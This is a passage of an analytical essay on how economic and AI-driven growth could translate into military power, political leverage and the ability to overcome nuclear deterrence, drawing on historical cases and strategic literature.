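Historians have usually credited the eventual success to better planning, especially the Controlled Materials Plan, under which officials rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) dispute this in *The Paradox of Planning*. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Output rose sharply from January 1942 and for most weapons peaked in late 1943, about two years after Pearl Harbor and more than three years after Roosevelt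 set up his first production agency in 1940. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the delay may simply have been the time it takes to build factories.

The American mobilization of World War II would probably be harder to repeat today. According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, unemployment was still around 17 percent at the end of the 1930s and much of industry stood idle. The United States could therefore expand arms production and consumer spending together. In an economy at full employment, new arms factories have to take workers from other firms.

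### Wars that end too soon

In 1939 Britain and France together produced almost a fifth more than Germany and Austria, not counting their empires. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. An American-style mobilisation would have been too slow to help. Germany also gained control of French industry and took between 30 and 40 percent of France's wartime output.

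A simple calculation shows why the length of a war matters so much. Suppose both sides lose a tenth of their weapons every month. One side starts with a million weapons and makes 50,000 a month. The other is richer but unprepared, with 300,000 weapons and factories that will eventually make 150,000 a month. If the war goes on, each side's stock settles where production just replaces losses:

long-run stock = monthly production ÷ monthly loss rate

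That gives the prepared side 500,000 weapons and the richer side 1.5 million, regardless of how many each started with, but the richer side has to survive until then.

| Months before the richer side's factories deliver | Worst odds it faces | Month in which it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 to 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 7.6 to 1 | 16 |
| 24 | 23 to 1 | 28 |

This overstates the richer side's chances, because a badly outnumbered army loses its weapons faster than its enemy does. With a two-year delay, the richer side survives only if something keeps the enemy away. The United States had two oceans, Britain had the Channel, and the Soviet Union had room to retreat, but France had none of these.

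Harrison sees the same pattern in both world wars. The attackers planned for quick victories, and economic strength began to matter only once those plans had failed, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. After that, the richer side could recover from its mistakes, as the Allies did after their failed landing at Gallipoli in the First World War. The Axis could not recover from Stalingrad in the Second. Kennedy's rule therefore holds better for whole wars between coalitions than for single campaigns, such as Germany's defeat of France in 1940.

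### Rich countries that gave up

The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan without running short of weapons. North Vietnam got most of its heavy arms from the Soviet Union and China, whose factories Washington would not bomb for fear of a much larger war. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon two years later. The American economy was roughly a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's. The Taliban fought mainly with rifles and home-made bombs, which they could replace with almost no industry, and they retook Kabul in August 2021.

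Production decides a war of attrition because both armies use up expensive equipment and neither government will stop while it can still fight. In these two wars, the weaker side needed little equipment and was fighting for control of its own country. The United States could leave without putting its own territory at risk, and eventually its voters and leaders decided that winning was not worth further fighting. Ten times as many American tanks would not have changed that decision. Uncrewed weapons might change such decisions somewhat, since a government that loses machines instead of soldiers may be willing to stay longer.

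### Shells, drones and ships

The war in Ukraine became a war of attrition after Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and it soon showed how little the West could produce. The United States was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month when Russia invaded. It set a target of 100,000 a month by late 2025. In the middle of that year, more than three years into the war, it was making only about 40,000, even though American industry had made such shells for generations.

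Drone production grew much faster, partly because drone makers can use motors, cameras and chips that civilian industry already produces in huge numbers. Ferguson reports that Ukraine was making and using 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day in mid-2026 and expected to make ten million over the year. He also reports that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, and that Russia loses about 35,000 soldiers a month but recruits only about 29,000. Some of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting favorable ones.

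Russia has a far larger economy and population than Ukraine, so one would have expected Russia to win based on their resources alone. The case fits Kennedy's rule better if Ukraine's coalition includes its backers, which are much richer than Russia, but they have sent Ukraine only a small part of what they could produce. Ferguson gives more weight to organisation, because Ukrainian drone makers adapt quickly while Russia's military institutions are corrupt and slow.

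In a long war between the United States and China, China would begin with more industry. It produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about a sixth. The gap in shipbuilding is far wider. CSIS calculated in 2025 that a single Chinese company built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than all American shipyards had built since the Second World War. During that war, American yards completed 208 merchant ships in December 1943 alone.

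Commercial shipyards cannot quickly switch to building destroyers, and China's advantage in factories doesn't determine how well its forces would fight. Ferguson points out that China has not fought a war since 1979 and lacks the battlefield data that military AI needs for training. But if losses were heavy and the war went on for years, China would be better placed to replace ships and drones.

### What automated factories would change

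Automation would speed up the training stage of mobilisation more than the construction stage. A general-purpose robot could switch from making washing machines to making drones with new software, and a better way to weld a hull could reach every shipyard the same day. That would remove most of the time America spent on training and practice. Construction would still be limited by the time concrete takes to set and by the supply of machine tools. Even so, cutting the delay from two years to three months would reduce the worst odds in the table from 23:1 to 4:1. An attacker hoping to repeat the German victory of 1940 would then have only a few months.

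Automated factories and uncrewed weapons would also end the competition between the army and industry for people. In 1943, a third of the shipyards on the US West Coast were behind schedule while the region was short of workers, and by mid-1945 the United States had more than 12 million people in uniform. A country with both technologies could probably also spend a larger share of its output on war than the 70 percent that Germany reached in 1943, because machines need no food or housing. China's larger population would then be less of an advantage over the United States.

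Losses would also be easier to replace. By the formula above, ten times the production supports ten times as many weapons in the field, or the same number at ten times the loss rate. This assumes that nuclear weapons do not end the war first.

Robots that are building weapons can't build more robots at the same time. If factories can double in number every year, a country that spends three years expanding before it makes drones will have eight times as many factories as one that makes only drones from the start. Kennedy warned that great powers weaken themselves when they spend too much on arms and too little on creating wealth, and the faster an economy can grow, the more wealth it loses by making that mistake. A leading country that wants to be overwhelmingly strong later therefore has a reason to stay lightly armed at first, but a better-prepared rival could still beat it during that period.

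Automated industry would also remain vulnerable to a blockade. Japan and Italy failed to mobilise fully for most of the Second World War, largely because the Allies cut off their imports of fuel and materials, and robot factories would need chips, magnets and metals that few countries make. Bombing might be less effective. German tank production almost tripled between 1942 and 1944 under heavy Allied air attack, and Harrison dates the collapse of the German economy to 1945, when armies were also invading from both sides. But an automated economy that depended on one or two chip plants would be much easier to cripple by bombing.

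## Turning wealth into political control

In Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, the leading country dominates the world without fighting, by becoming so rich that nobody can refuse it. This works only if output gives its owner some power over people in other countries, and great wealth has often given less power than one might expect.

### Why total output misleads

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that a country's power comes from what is left after it has met costs such as feeding and policing its people. GDP includes those costs, so a poor country with a huge population, as China was in 1938, can have a large GDP and little to spare for influence abroad. No statistical office publishes a figure for what is left, so Beckley approximates it by multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

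Maddison's estimates for Britain and China show how much difference this makes.

| | China's GDP as a multiple of Britain's | Britain's GDP per person as a multiple of China's | Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 6.3 | 2.8 | China ahead by 2.2 to 1 |
| 1850 | 3.9 | 3.9 | Level |
| 1870 | 1.9 | 6.0 | Britain ahead by 3.2 to 1 |

Measured by GDP alone, China stays ahead of Britain throughout the period. Beckley's measure shows the balance shifting to Britain, but slightly too late, because Britain had already won the first Opium War by 1842.

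Beckley tested his measure on wars and lesser disputes over the past two centuries. It predicted the winner more often than GDP did, and more often than a widely used index that combines troops, military spending, population, steel and energy. When he substituted it for that index in other scholars' statistical studies, most of their models fitted the data better. The measure is still far from reliable. For example, it would have predicted that the United States would win in Vietnam.

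If the United States produces 25 percent of world output and China produces 20 percent with four times as many people, Beckley's measure puts America ahead by about six to one. Adjusting for China's lower prices makes its economy roughly a third larger than America's and reduces the American lead to a little over two to one.

GDP times GDP per person would probably overstate the gains from automated growth. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, so if robots raised a country's output tenfold and its population stayed the same, its score would rise a hundredfold. Its surplus would grow much less. Suppose the country produced 100 units before the change and needed 50 to support its people. If it then produced 1,000 and still needed 50, its surplus would rise from 50 to 950, which is 19 times as much. The increase would be smaller if its people also wanted to live better.

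### A rich country with a weak government

A rich country may turn little of its wealth into military power or territory. Zakaria (1999), in *From Wealth to Power*, asks why the United States, the richest country in the world by 1885, was still a minor power. The Mises Review's *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (1998) quotes some of his evidence. In about 1890 the American army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and the navy was weaker than Italy's. Since 1865, Britain and France had each taken more than three million square miles of colonies, while the United States had acquired Alaska, the Midway Islands and the right to use bases in Samoa.

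Zakaria attributes this to America being "a strong nation with a weak state". Leaders can use only the part of a country's wealth that their government can extract, and Congress kept that part small. Presidents also needed two thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. In 1869 Ulysses Grant's government signed a treaty to annex the Dominican Republic, but the Senate rejected it the next year. Over the next two decades the federal government hired more professional officials and the presidency gained power over Congress. By 1900 William McKinley could send troops to China without asking Congress.

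According to Sabet's review of *From Wealth to Power* (2000), Zakaria tested his theory on 54 opportunities to expand American influence between 1865 and 1908. Of the 22 before 1889, 15 fit his theory, two fit the rival theory that countries expand when they feel threatened, and five fit neither clearly. After 1889 the United States took 25 of its 32 opportunities.

The count is weaker evidence for Zakaria's theory than it appears. The Mises Review objects that he treats both expansion and restraint as confirmation, so almost no outcome could count against the theory. Times Higher Education's *A theory of growing concerns* (1998) calls the theory a near-tautology and notes that Zakaria admits it does not explain American policy in the 1930s. Sabet adds that economic growth created the need for a professional bureaucracy, which makes it hard to separate state strength from national wealth.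 He also thinks Zakaria gives too little weight to the debt and exhaustion that followed the Civil War.

The United States took about a generation to turn its industrial wealth into influence abroad, at least partly because of its political system. AI could shorten such a delay by doing much of a government's administrative work. But the government would still have to tax the companies that owned the AI, and those companies would have a great deal of money to spend on resisting.

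A country that built AGI would not automatically dominate either. CNAS warns in its August 2026 study that turning the technology into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Growth is only one of the five mechanisms in the study, and the others could add to the effect of growth or cancel it. Influence over what people read and watch could win foreign support that money had failed to buy. New weapons could give a rich country's threats more force. Losing control of the AI would hurt the country that built it, perhaps badly. Political unrest at home might hurt it too, which is why CNAS wants programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

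The study also describes four phases, from one in which the United States and China are both pursuing AGI to one in which both have it. If China gets AGI first, CNAS wants the United States to be ready to catch up by reverse-engineering or stealing the technology.

### Trade and vital supplies

The classic account of power through trade is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman. He distinguished two ways that trade can make a country more powerful. Imports can supply things it needs for war, which he called the supply effect. Trade also gives a country influence over its partners if an interruption would hurt them more than it would hurt that country. Eichengreen recalls that the book received little attention when it came out, and now sees it as the start of a flourishing field, geoeconomics. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign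 Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025) describes that field as the study of how governments use economic strength to influence foreigners they do not control.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for 1 to 2 percent of Germany's. Ending this trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a minor problem for Germany.

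Later research suggests that German policy was less effective than it seemed. *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (Ritschl, 2001) used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the adjusted pattern of trade resembled that of 1913. This weakens the claim that the Nazis exploited their neighbours through trade, but dependence can give a country leverage whatever its cause.

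Yugoslavia fits Hirschman's argument less well. It too relied heavily on German trade, and its government joined Germany's alliance in March 1941. Two days later, officers in Belgrade overthrew that government, and Germany then invaded. Bulgaria had joined the same month, but a German army was waiting on its border, so trade alone can't explain its decision.

A country that had outgrown the world would have Hirschman's advantage to an extreme degree. If it produced 99 percent of world output and one other country produced the other 1 percent, trade worth half of the smaller country's output would equal about half a percent of the leader's output.

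A country does not need a large economy to control a vital input. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors and missiles. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for several of these metals. Within weeks, some Western carmakers had stopped production lines because they had no magnets. That summer the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to restore supplies.

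Such leverage can disappear once the supplier uses it. Russia provided about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and cut most of its pipeline deliveries the following year. European governments paid very high prices, found other suppliers and kept arming Ukraine. By 2023 Russia's share had fallen to about 15 percent. A leader in AI would have more leverage if its customers had no other supplier of comparable AI, and less if they could run last year's open-weight models instead.

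### Buying the canal, and losing it

A very rich country could also buy what it wanted, perhaps even most of the world's factories. Money would not be the obstacle for a leader with 99 percent of world output. The world's physical capital is now worth roughly four times its annual output. If that ratio held in every country, buying all the other countries' physical capital would cost the leader about 4 percent of one year's output, at least before the sellers raised their prices.

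Owning an asset in another country does not give the owner political control, as Britain's experience in Egypt shows. In 1875 Egypt's ruler was nearly bankrupt, and the British government bought his 44 percent of the Suez Canal Company for £4 million. The shares were an excellent investment, but when a nationalist movement threatened British and French interests, Britain sent an army and occupied the country in 1882. Egypt nationalised the company in July 1956, a few weeks after the last British troops had left.

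Britain, France and Israel then invaded, and the United States used its financial power to stop them. The pound was under heavy pressure, and Washington refused to support it or to let Britain borrow from the International Monetary Fund until British troops withdrew. Britain gave way within weeks. The threat worked so well because Britain needed dollars urgently, was an American ally, and could give up the canal without endangering itself.

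Finance gives less leverage over a government that would lose less from cutting financial ties. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Their countries together produced roughly half of world output, about 25 times Russia's share, but Russia kept fighting. It could still sell oil to China and India.

Creditors do not automatically have the upper hand either. When Germany stopped paying its foreign debts in the 1930s, some creditors fared better than others. Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024) find that each creditor country's response depended on its economic leverage over Germany and on which interest groups had influence at home. Britain bought a lot from Germany, so in 1934 it could threaten to seize what British importers owed German exporters, and its bondholders kept receiving interest. Britain's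 leverage came from its market, since the bonds gave their owners no way to make Germany pay.

### A coalition that others would want to join

Offering benefits may create less resentment than threatening losses. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, and the governments that took the money agreed to cooperate with each other and open up trade. American officials also used the aid to apply pressure. In 1949 they warned the Netherlands that it might lose its share if it kept fighting to hold on to Indonesia, and the Dutch gave up the colony that December.

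People who receive such offers have reason to ask how long the generosity will last. In a Central European University thesis, Asenova describes how Nazi Germany attracted small states with economic benefits in the early 1930s, then exploited them during the war. Soviet policy in eastern Europe moved in the opposite direction, from military occupation and exploitation towards economic concessions.

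Mateusz points out that advocates of a race to AGI rarely explain what the winner should do next. Dario Amodei is an exception, having proposed an "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. This coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, deny advanced chips to its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for help promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would become isolated, until they preferred to stop competing and accept the benefits.

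Each half of this plan covers a weakness in the other. Benefits alone might not persuade a government that cares more about staying in power than about growth, and military superiority alone would frighten neutral countries, which might then side with the coalition's opponents. But the two halves also conflict. A government that accepts the coalition's medicines and AI services comes to depend on an alliance that could defeat it in war, and a promise of good treatment is less credible once nobody can enforce it. For an autocrat, supporting democracy could also mean losing office, which is a lot to give up for faster growth.

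Amodei later argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He worries about mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, swarms of autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy. He finds the last two harder to judge, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. The Decoder reports that his main concern about these two is too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could command forces that used to need the cooperation of thousands.

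He still wants to use AI against autocracies, including to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. This goes well beyond waiting for them to accept a good offer. An autocrat who read it might doubt that the coalition would leave his government in place after he stopped competing.

CNAS recommends that the United States offer forms of AGI that are compatible with democracy, while avoiding unnecessary limits on other countries' decisions. That would probably attract more partners than Amodei's stricter terms, but it would give Washington less say over what those partners did.

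### Would 99 percent be enough?

All these peaceful methods rely on something the other country wants, such as customers, supplies, credit or a share in the benefits. A government can refuse if it doesn't want any of them badly enough.

North Korea is a real example of a small economy under pressure from a much larger one. It produces less than a thousandth of world output. The United Nations has imposed sanctions on it since its first nuclear test in 2006, but it has carried out five more tests since then. The comparison is imperfect because the rest of the world does not act as one, and China has kept North Korea supplied with fuel and food. If a single country had 99 percent of world output, its target would have no such supplier, so that country could probably impose far more hardship. The hardship still might not change the target government's mind, since North Korea's leaders stayed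 in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Mateusz offers the more extreme case of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people number at most a few hundred and have Stone Age technology. They have violently resisted attempts at contact, and nobody has found a morally acceptable way to change how they live. Mateusz grants that outsiders have little to gain from the island. India could easily land troops there, but it chooses to keep visitors away. The islanders are therefore free because India tolerates it, and they have no say in what happens elsewhere.

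If one leader had 99 percent of world output, a country that wanted to be left alone might keep its government, language and laws, but the leader would decide who used space, the high seas and most of the world's minerals. If the leader spent just over 1 percent of its output on its armed forces, its military budget would equal the entire output of the rest of the world.

Forethought's claim therefore holds only in a limited sense. Bostrom's definition requires an advantage large enough to "enable" complete world domination. A 99 percent share might well be enough if the leader's government could draw on the wealth and its weapons worked. But the leader would have to use or threaten force to control a country that refused every offer, and its domination would then involve aggression. Davidson suggests that a leader might credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty so that they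 would not resist its expansion into space. A leader that kept this promise would not govern those countries, even if it owned nearly everything.

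## Whether nuclear weapons limit what growth can buy

North Korea can refuse every offer partly because nobody can safely invade it. The American economy is almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's and about 15 times as large as Russia's, but Washington struggles to get its way with either government. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, attribute this largely to the two countries' nuclear weapons. If they are right, a country could outgrow the rest of the world and still have to leave its nuclear-armed rivals alone, unless growth also gave it a way to disarm them.

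### Why a few warheads can be enough

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if part of it would survive. Forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage have what strategists call second-strike capability. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways to achieve this: a country can put its weapons in reinforced silos, move and hide them, or have so many of such different kinds that no attack would destroy them all. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.

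A country does not need a large or advanced economy to build nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. The first bombs contained no computers, and long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, estimates that an intercontinental missile costs about $42 million, including maintenance and a silo. At that price, a country with North Korea's output of roughly $30 billion a year could buy 100 missiles over ten years for about 1.4 percent of its output, though developing them and making the warheads would cost extra.

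A warhead does the same damage whether its owner is rich or poor, and a rich attacker has little to gain from conquest. A country that produced 99 percent of world output could gain at most the remaining 1 percent by conquering everyone else, while one warhead that survived the attack could kill hundreds of thousands of its people.

Sam Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that nuclear weapons make contests depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves". The advantage goes to the side that cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. A government defending its own existence usually cares more than one that wants to overthrow it.

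### What deterrence does not protect

For the same reason, a nuclear threat can protect only some of a country's interests. Goldstein and Salib note that America's arsenal did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because nobody would have believed that the United States would risk its own cities over that invasion. They expect that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still deter an invasion of its territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner could also fight more proxy wars and expect to win them.

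Political scientists call a version of this the stability–instability paradox, after work by Glenn Snyder. Mutual fear of nuclear war discourages all-out war but leaves room for smaller conflicts. *Revisiting the Stability–Instability Paradox in AI-Enabled Warfare* warns that small conflicts between nuclear-armed states increase the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation.

Nuclear weapons only partly protect even a country's home territory. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists recent attacks on countries that have nuclear weapons or probably do. Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, including some connected with its nuclear forces, and Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities. India and Pakistan struck far across each other's borders in May 2025. But none of these attacks came close to conquering the country attacked or destroying its arsenal.

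Nuclear weapons would not protect most of what a growing leader would want. A rival would lose its share of markets, minerals and space gradually, and no single loss would be worth a nuclear war. The leader in Davidson's argument could therefore reach 99 percent of world output with every rival's arsenal intact, unless a rival used nuclear threats early to stop the growth. The leader could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the military supremacy that Aschenbrenner expects would require overcoming deterrence.

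### The case that a large lead would break it

A country can undermine a rival's second strike in three general ways. It can destroy the weapons before launch, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot the missiles down.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. But that attack is a poor guide to nuclear war. Moric writes that about half of the ballistic missiles Iran launched in its two attacks that year failed on their own. The United States is also about 450 times as large as the area that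 Israel's Iron Dome defends, and long-range missiles fly higher and faster.

Lieber and Press base their case on technology that already exists. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, better guidance had raised this to about 90 percent. Hiding weapons has also become harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States has since acquired much better sensors and processes their data faster. Submarines were sometimes vulnerable even during the Cold War, when the US Navy at times followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

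Lieber and Press think powerful countries can still protect their arsenals well enough to deter attack, but weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle to do so. A powerful country that fell far behind in an AI-driven economy could have the same problem.

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, connects this trend to growth. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, defending costs far more than attacking. If the leader alone has advanced AI and its interceptors fall to $100,000 each, it can build them faster than its rival can afford to build missiles. Greater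 accuracy could also permit much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks an attack might then kill tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of tens of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold saving is weaker than his argument needs. He looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration takes 21 to 22 percent. Most of that is office work that AI might do. But even if AI cut both to zero, the companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their costs, so their products would become only two or three times cheaper. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to remove 70 to 80 percent of the cost of making and launching the rockets. He partly answers this by saying that components are expensive for similar reasons. For example, a device that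 a satellite uses to measure its orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He also leaves out robots, which could lower the cost further.

### Two hundred warheads

Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and its attacker can stop each one with a probability of 0.99, either on the ground or in flight. On average, two get through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping every warhead follows from a formula that Wilkening (1999) gives in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*:

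chance of stopping all = (chance of stopping one)^(number of warheads)

Here that is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The attacker would therefore lose at least one target in almost seven attempts out of eight.

| Warheads | Average number that get through at 0.99 each | Chance of stopping all at 0.99 each | Chance of stopping all at 0.999 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |
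| 200 | 2 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 37% |

To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 200 warheads, the attacker could let through no more than about one in 20,000. Small arsenals are much more vulnerable, as Lieber and Press argue. A country that feels threatened can greatly improve its position by building more warheads.

Assuming that interceptors miss independently of each other is generous, because it makes near-perfect defence look like something an attacker can buy. If each interceptor hits nine times out of ten and misses are unrelated, the chance of stopping a warhead is 0.99 with two interceptors, 0.999 with three and 0.9999 with four. Real misses often have a common cause, such as a radar that fails or software that mistakes a warhead for a decoy. After an American interceptor failed a test in 2013, reportedly because of its battery, the Missile Defense Agency said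 it would fix every interceptor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The fault had not appeared in earlier, easier tests.

If there is a 5 percent chance of a fault that disables the whole defence, the attacker's chance of stopping every warhead can't exceed 95 percent, however many interceptors it builds. With two interceptors per warhead, an average of two of the 200 warheads get through when the defence works, and all 200 get through when the fault occurs. The possibility of the fault therefore raises the overall average from two to about 12.

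Shared faults could also make a perfect result more likely in one special case, where the only possible failure is a 1 percent chance that everything fails together. Each warhead would still have a 99 percent chance of being stopped, and the attacker would stop all 200 in 99 attempts out of 100. In the remaining attempt all 200 would get through, and an intelligent opponent would be looking for a way to cause that failure.

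### What a hundredfold economy can buy

Missile defence has long cost more than the missiles it is meant to stop. *Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike* (Moric and Kadyshev, 2025) estimates what the United States would have to spend to stop 90 percent of a large attack. If each interceptor hits 90 percent of the time and never mistakes a decoy for a warhead, the defender spends about $8 for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles. If each interceptor hits half the time and cannot recognise decoys, the defender spends about $70.

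If a follower spends 1 percent of its output on missiles aimed at the leader, the share of output the leader needs to defend itself depends on how much larger its economy is.

| Leader's output compared with the follower's | Cost to the leader at $8 per dollar | Cost to the leader at $70 per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 70% |
| 10 times | 0.8% | 7% |
| 100 times | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A leader with a hundredfold advantage could therefore win this contest even at very unfavourable cost ratios. It would not need Pimpale's tenfold saving, which by itself would lower the two ratios only to 0.8 and 7. Costlow (2022) argues in *A Curious Criterion* that cost per missile is in any case a poor test of missile defence, partly because it assumes that the opponent knows the true costs. The test matters much less when one side is a hundred times richer.

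At the spending levels in the table, a tenth of the warheads, or 20 out of 200, still get through. A leader whose interceptors hit half the time would need 15 for each target, instead of about four, to have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 200 warheads. It could probably afford them, since even four times the highest figure in the bottom row is less than 3 percent of its output. But extra interceptors help only against independent misses, not against faults they all share. The leader could reduce shared faults by building several different systems, though these might still have the same faults if the same AI designed them all.

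The follower also keeps its existing resources. Even if the leader's economy grows a hundredfold while Russia's stays as it is today, Russia can still afford more missiles and decoys. It also claims to be developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could reach coastal cities while bypassing missile defences.

Forecasts that technology is about to favour the defence have been wrong before. In 1985, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* predicted that cheaper computers, sensors and space launches would tip the cost ratio against attacking missiles. All three became much cheaper, but forty years later Moric and Kadyshev still found the ratio heavily in the attacker's favour.

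### Why the defender has the easier task

An attacker has to defeat every part of an arsenal at nearly the same moment, because the defender can retaliate with only a few surviving weapons. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face as many warheads as the whole arsenal in the earlier example. He and Nikita Lalwani expect AI to help find submarines and mobile launchers, but think detection will remain probabilistic. Seawater blocks most signals, the oceans are getting noisier, and submarines are getting quieter.

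The defender can often respond cheaply. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, or drive its real launchers faster, which enlarges the area an attacker has to search. None of these requires AI as good as the leader's. The defender could also use its own AI, even if somewhat worse, to feed false information to the leader's sensors.

Interference with command is the hardest of the three routes to judge, because it depends on software flaws that outsiders cannot see. Nuclear powers guard against this by keeping several separate networks. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country can also disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Britain's submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the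 government no longer exists, so cutting off communication from London might not prevent retaliation.

Delaney also doubts that more speculative methods, such as sabotage by miniature drones, would disable every weapon, and thinks dozens of warheads might remain. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a country achieve its aims, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with almost no losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might still hesitate because it could lose several cities.

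No government can rehearse such an attack on the real target, a difficulty Fearon also raises. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might well doubt it, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

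How many losses a leader would accept is a political question. Most academic specialists hold that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would be of little use, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long given more weight to limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If a rival believed that Washington thought this way, it would find American threats more frightening, even if Washington never intended to strike. A growing lead could therefore weaken deterrence in a crisis well before it made a disarming attack safe.

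This seems the most plausible way for growth to affect the nuclear balance. A lead of a few months looks too short for a disarming attack, because the attack would need so much hardware. Several years of superintelligence and automated industry might be enough, especially against an arsenal of a few dozen warheads. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter between the 1960s and the 1980s, and for a time the US Navy tracked them well, though never well enough for a disarming strike. Soviet silos would have survived in any case.

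Adapting has dangers of its own. A government that fears for its command system might let junior officers launch weapons, or build a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system could. Goldstein and Salib add that a desperate state could threaten to detonate its weapons at home and cause a nuclear winter, which missile defence could not prevent. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, AI might both strengthen deterrence and make an accidental war more likely.

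### What would show that the limit is weakening

Missile defence tests would provide some of the clearest evidence. According to Moric, America's main interceptors against intercontinental missiles have hit their targets in 56 percent of tests, which were held under controlled conditions and never involved a missile carrying several warheads. Repeated success against surprise launches with many decoys would be a real change, particularly if the remaining misses had causes unrelated to one another. Budgets are much weaker evidence. In May 2025 President Trump announced an initial $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and promised to end the missile threat by the end of his term. Comparing the price and production rate of working interceptors with those of missiles and decoys would be more informative.

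The best evidence that submarines have become easier to find might come from the countries that own them, because a navy can test detection methods on its own submarines but not on a rival's whole fleet. The United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does. If it began moving those warheads to other launchers without an obvious budgetary or political reason, that would suggest it no longer trusted its submarines to stay hidden.

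A rival's nuclear build-up is harder to interpret, because governments add weapons when they are afraid, whether or not the fear is justified. It would be more telling if a country with a large and varied arsenal began conceding matters it had always treated as vital, such as its borders or form of government.

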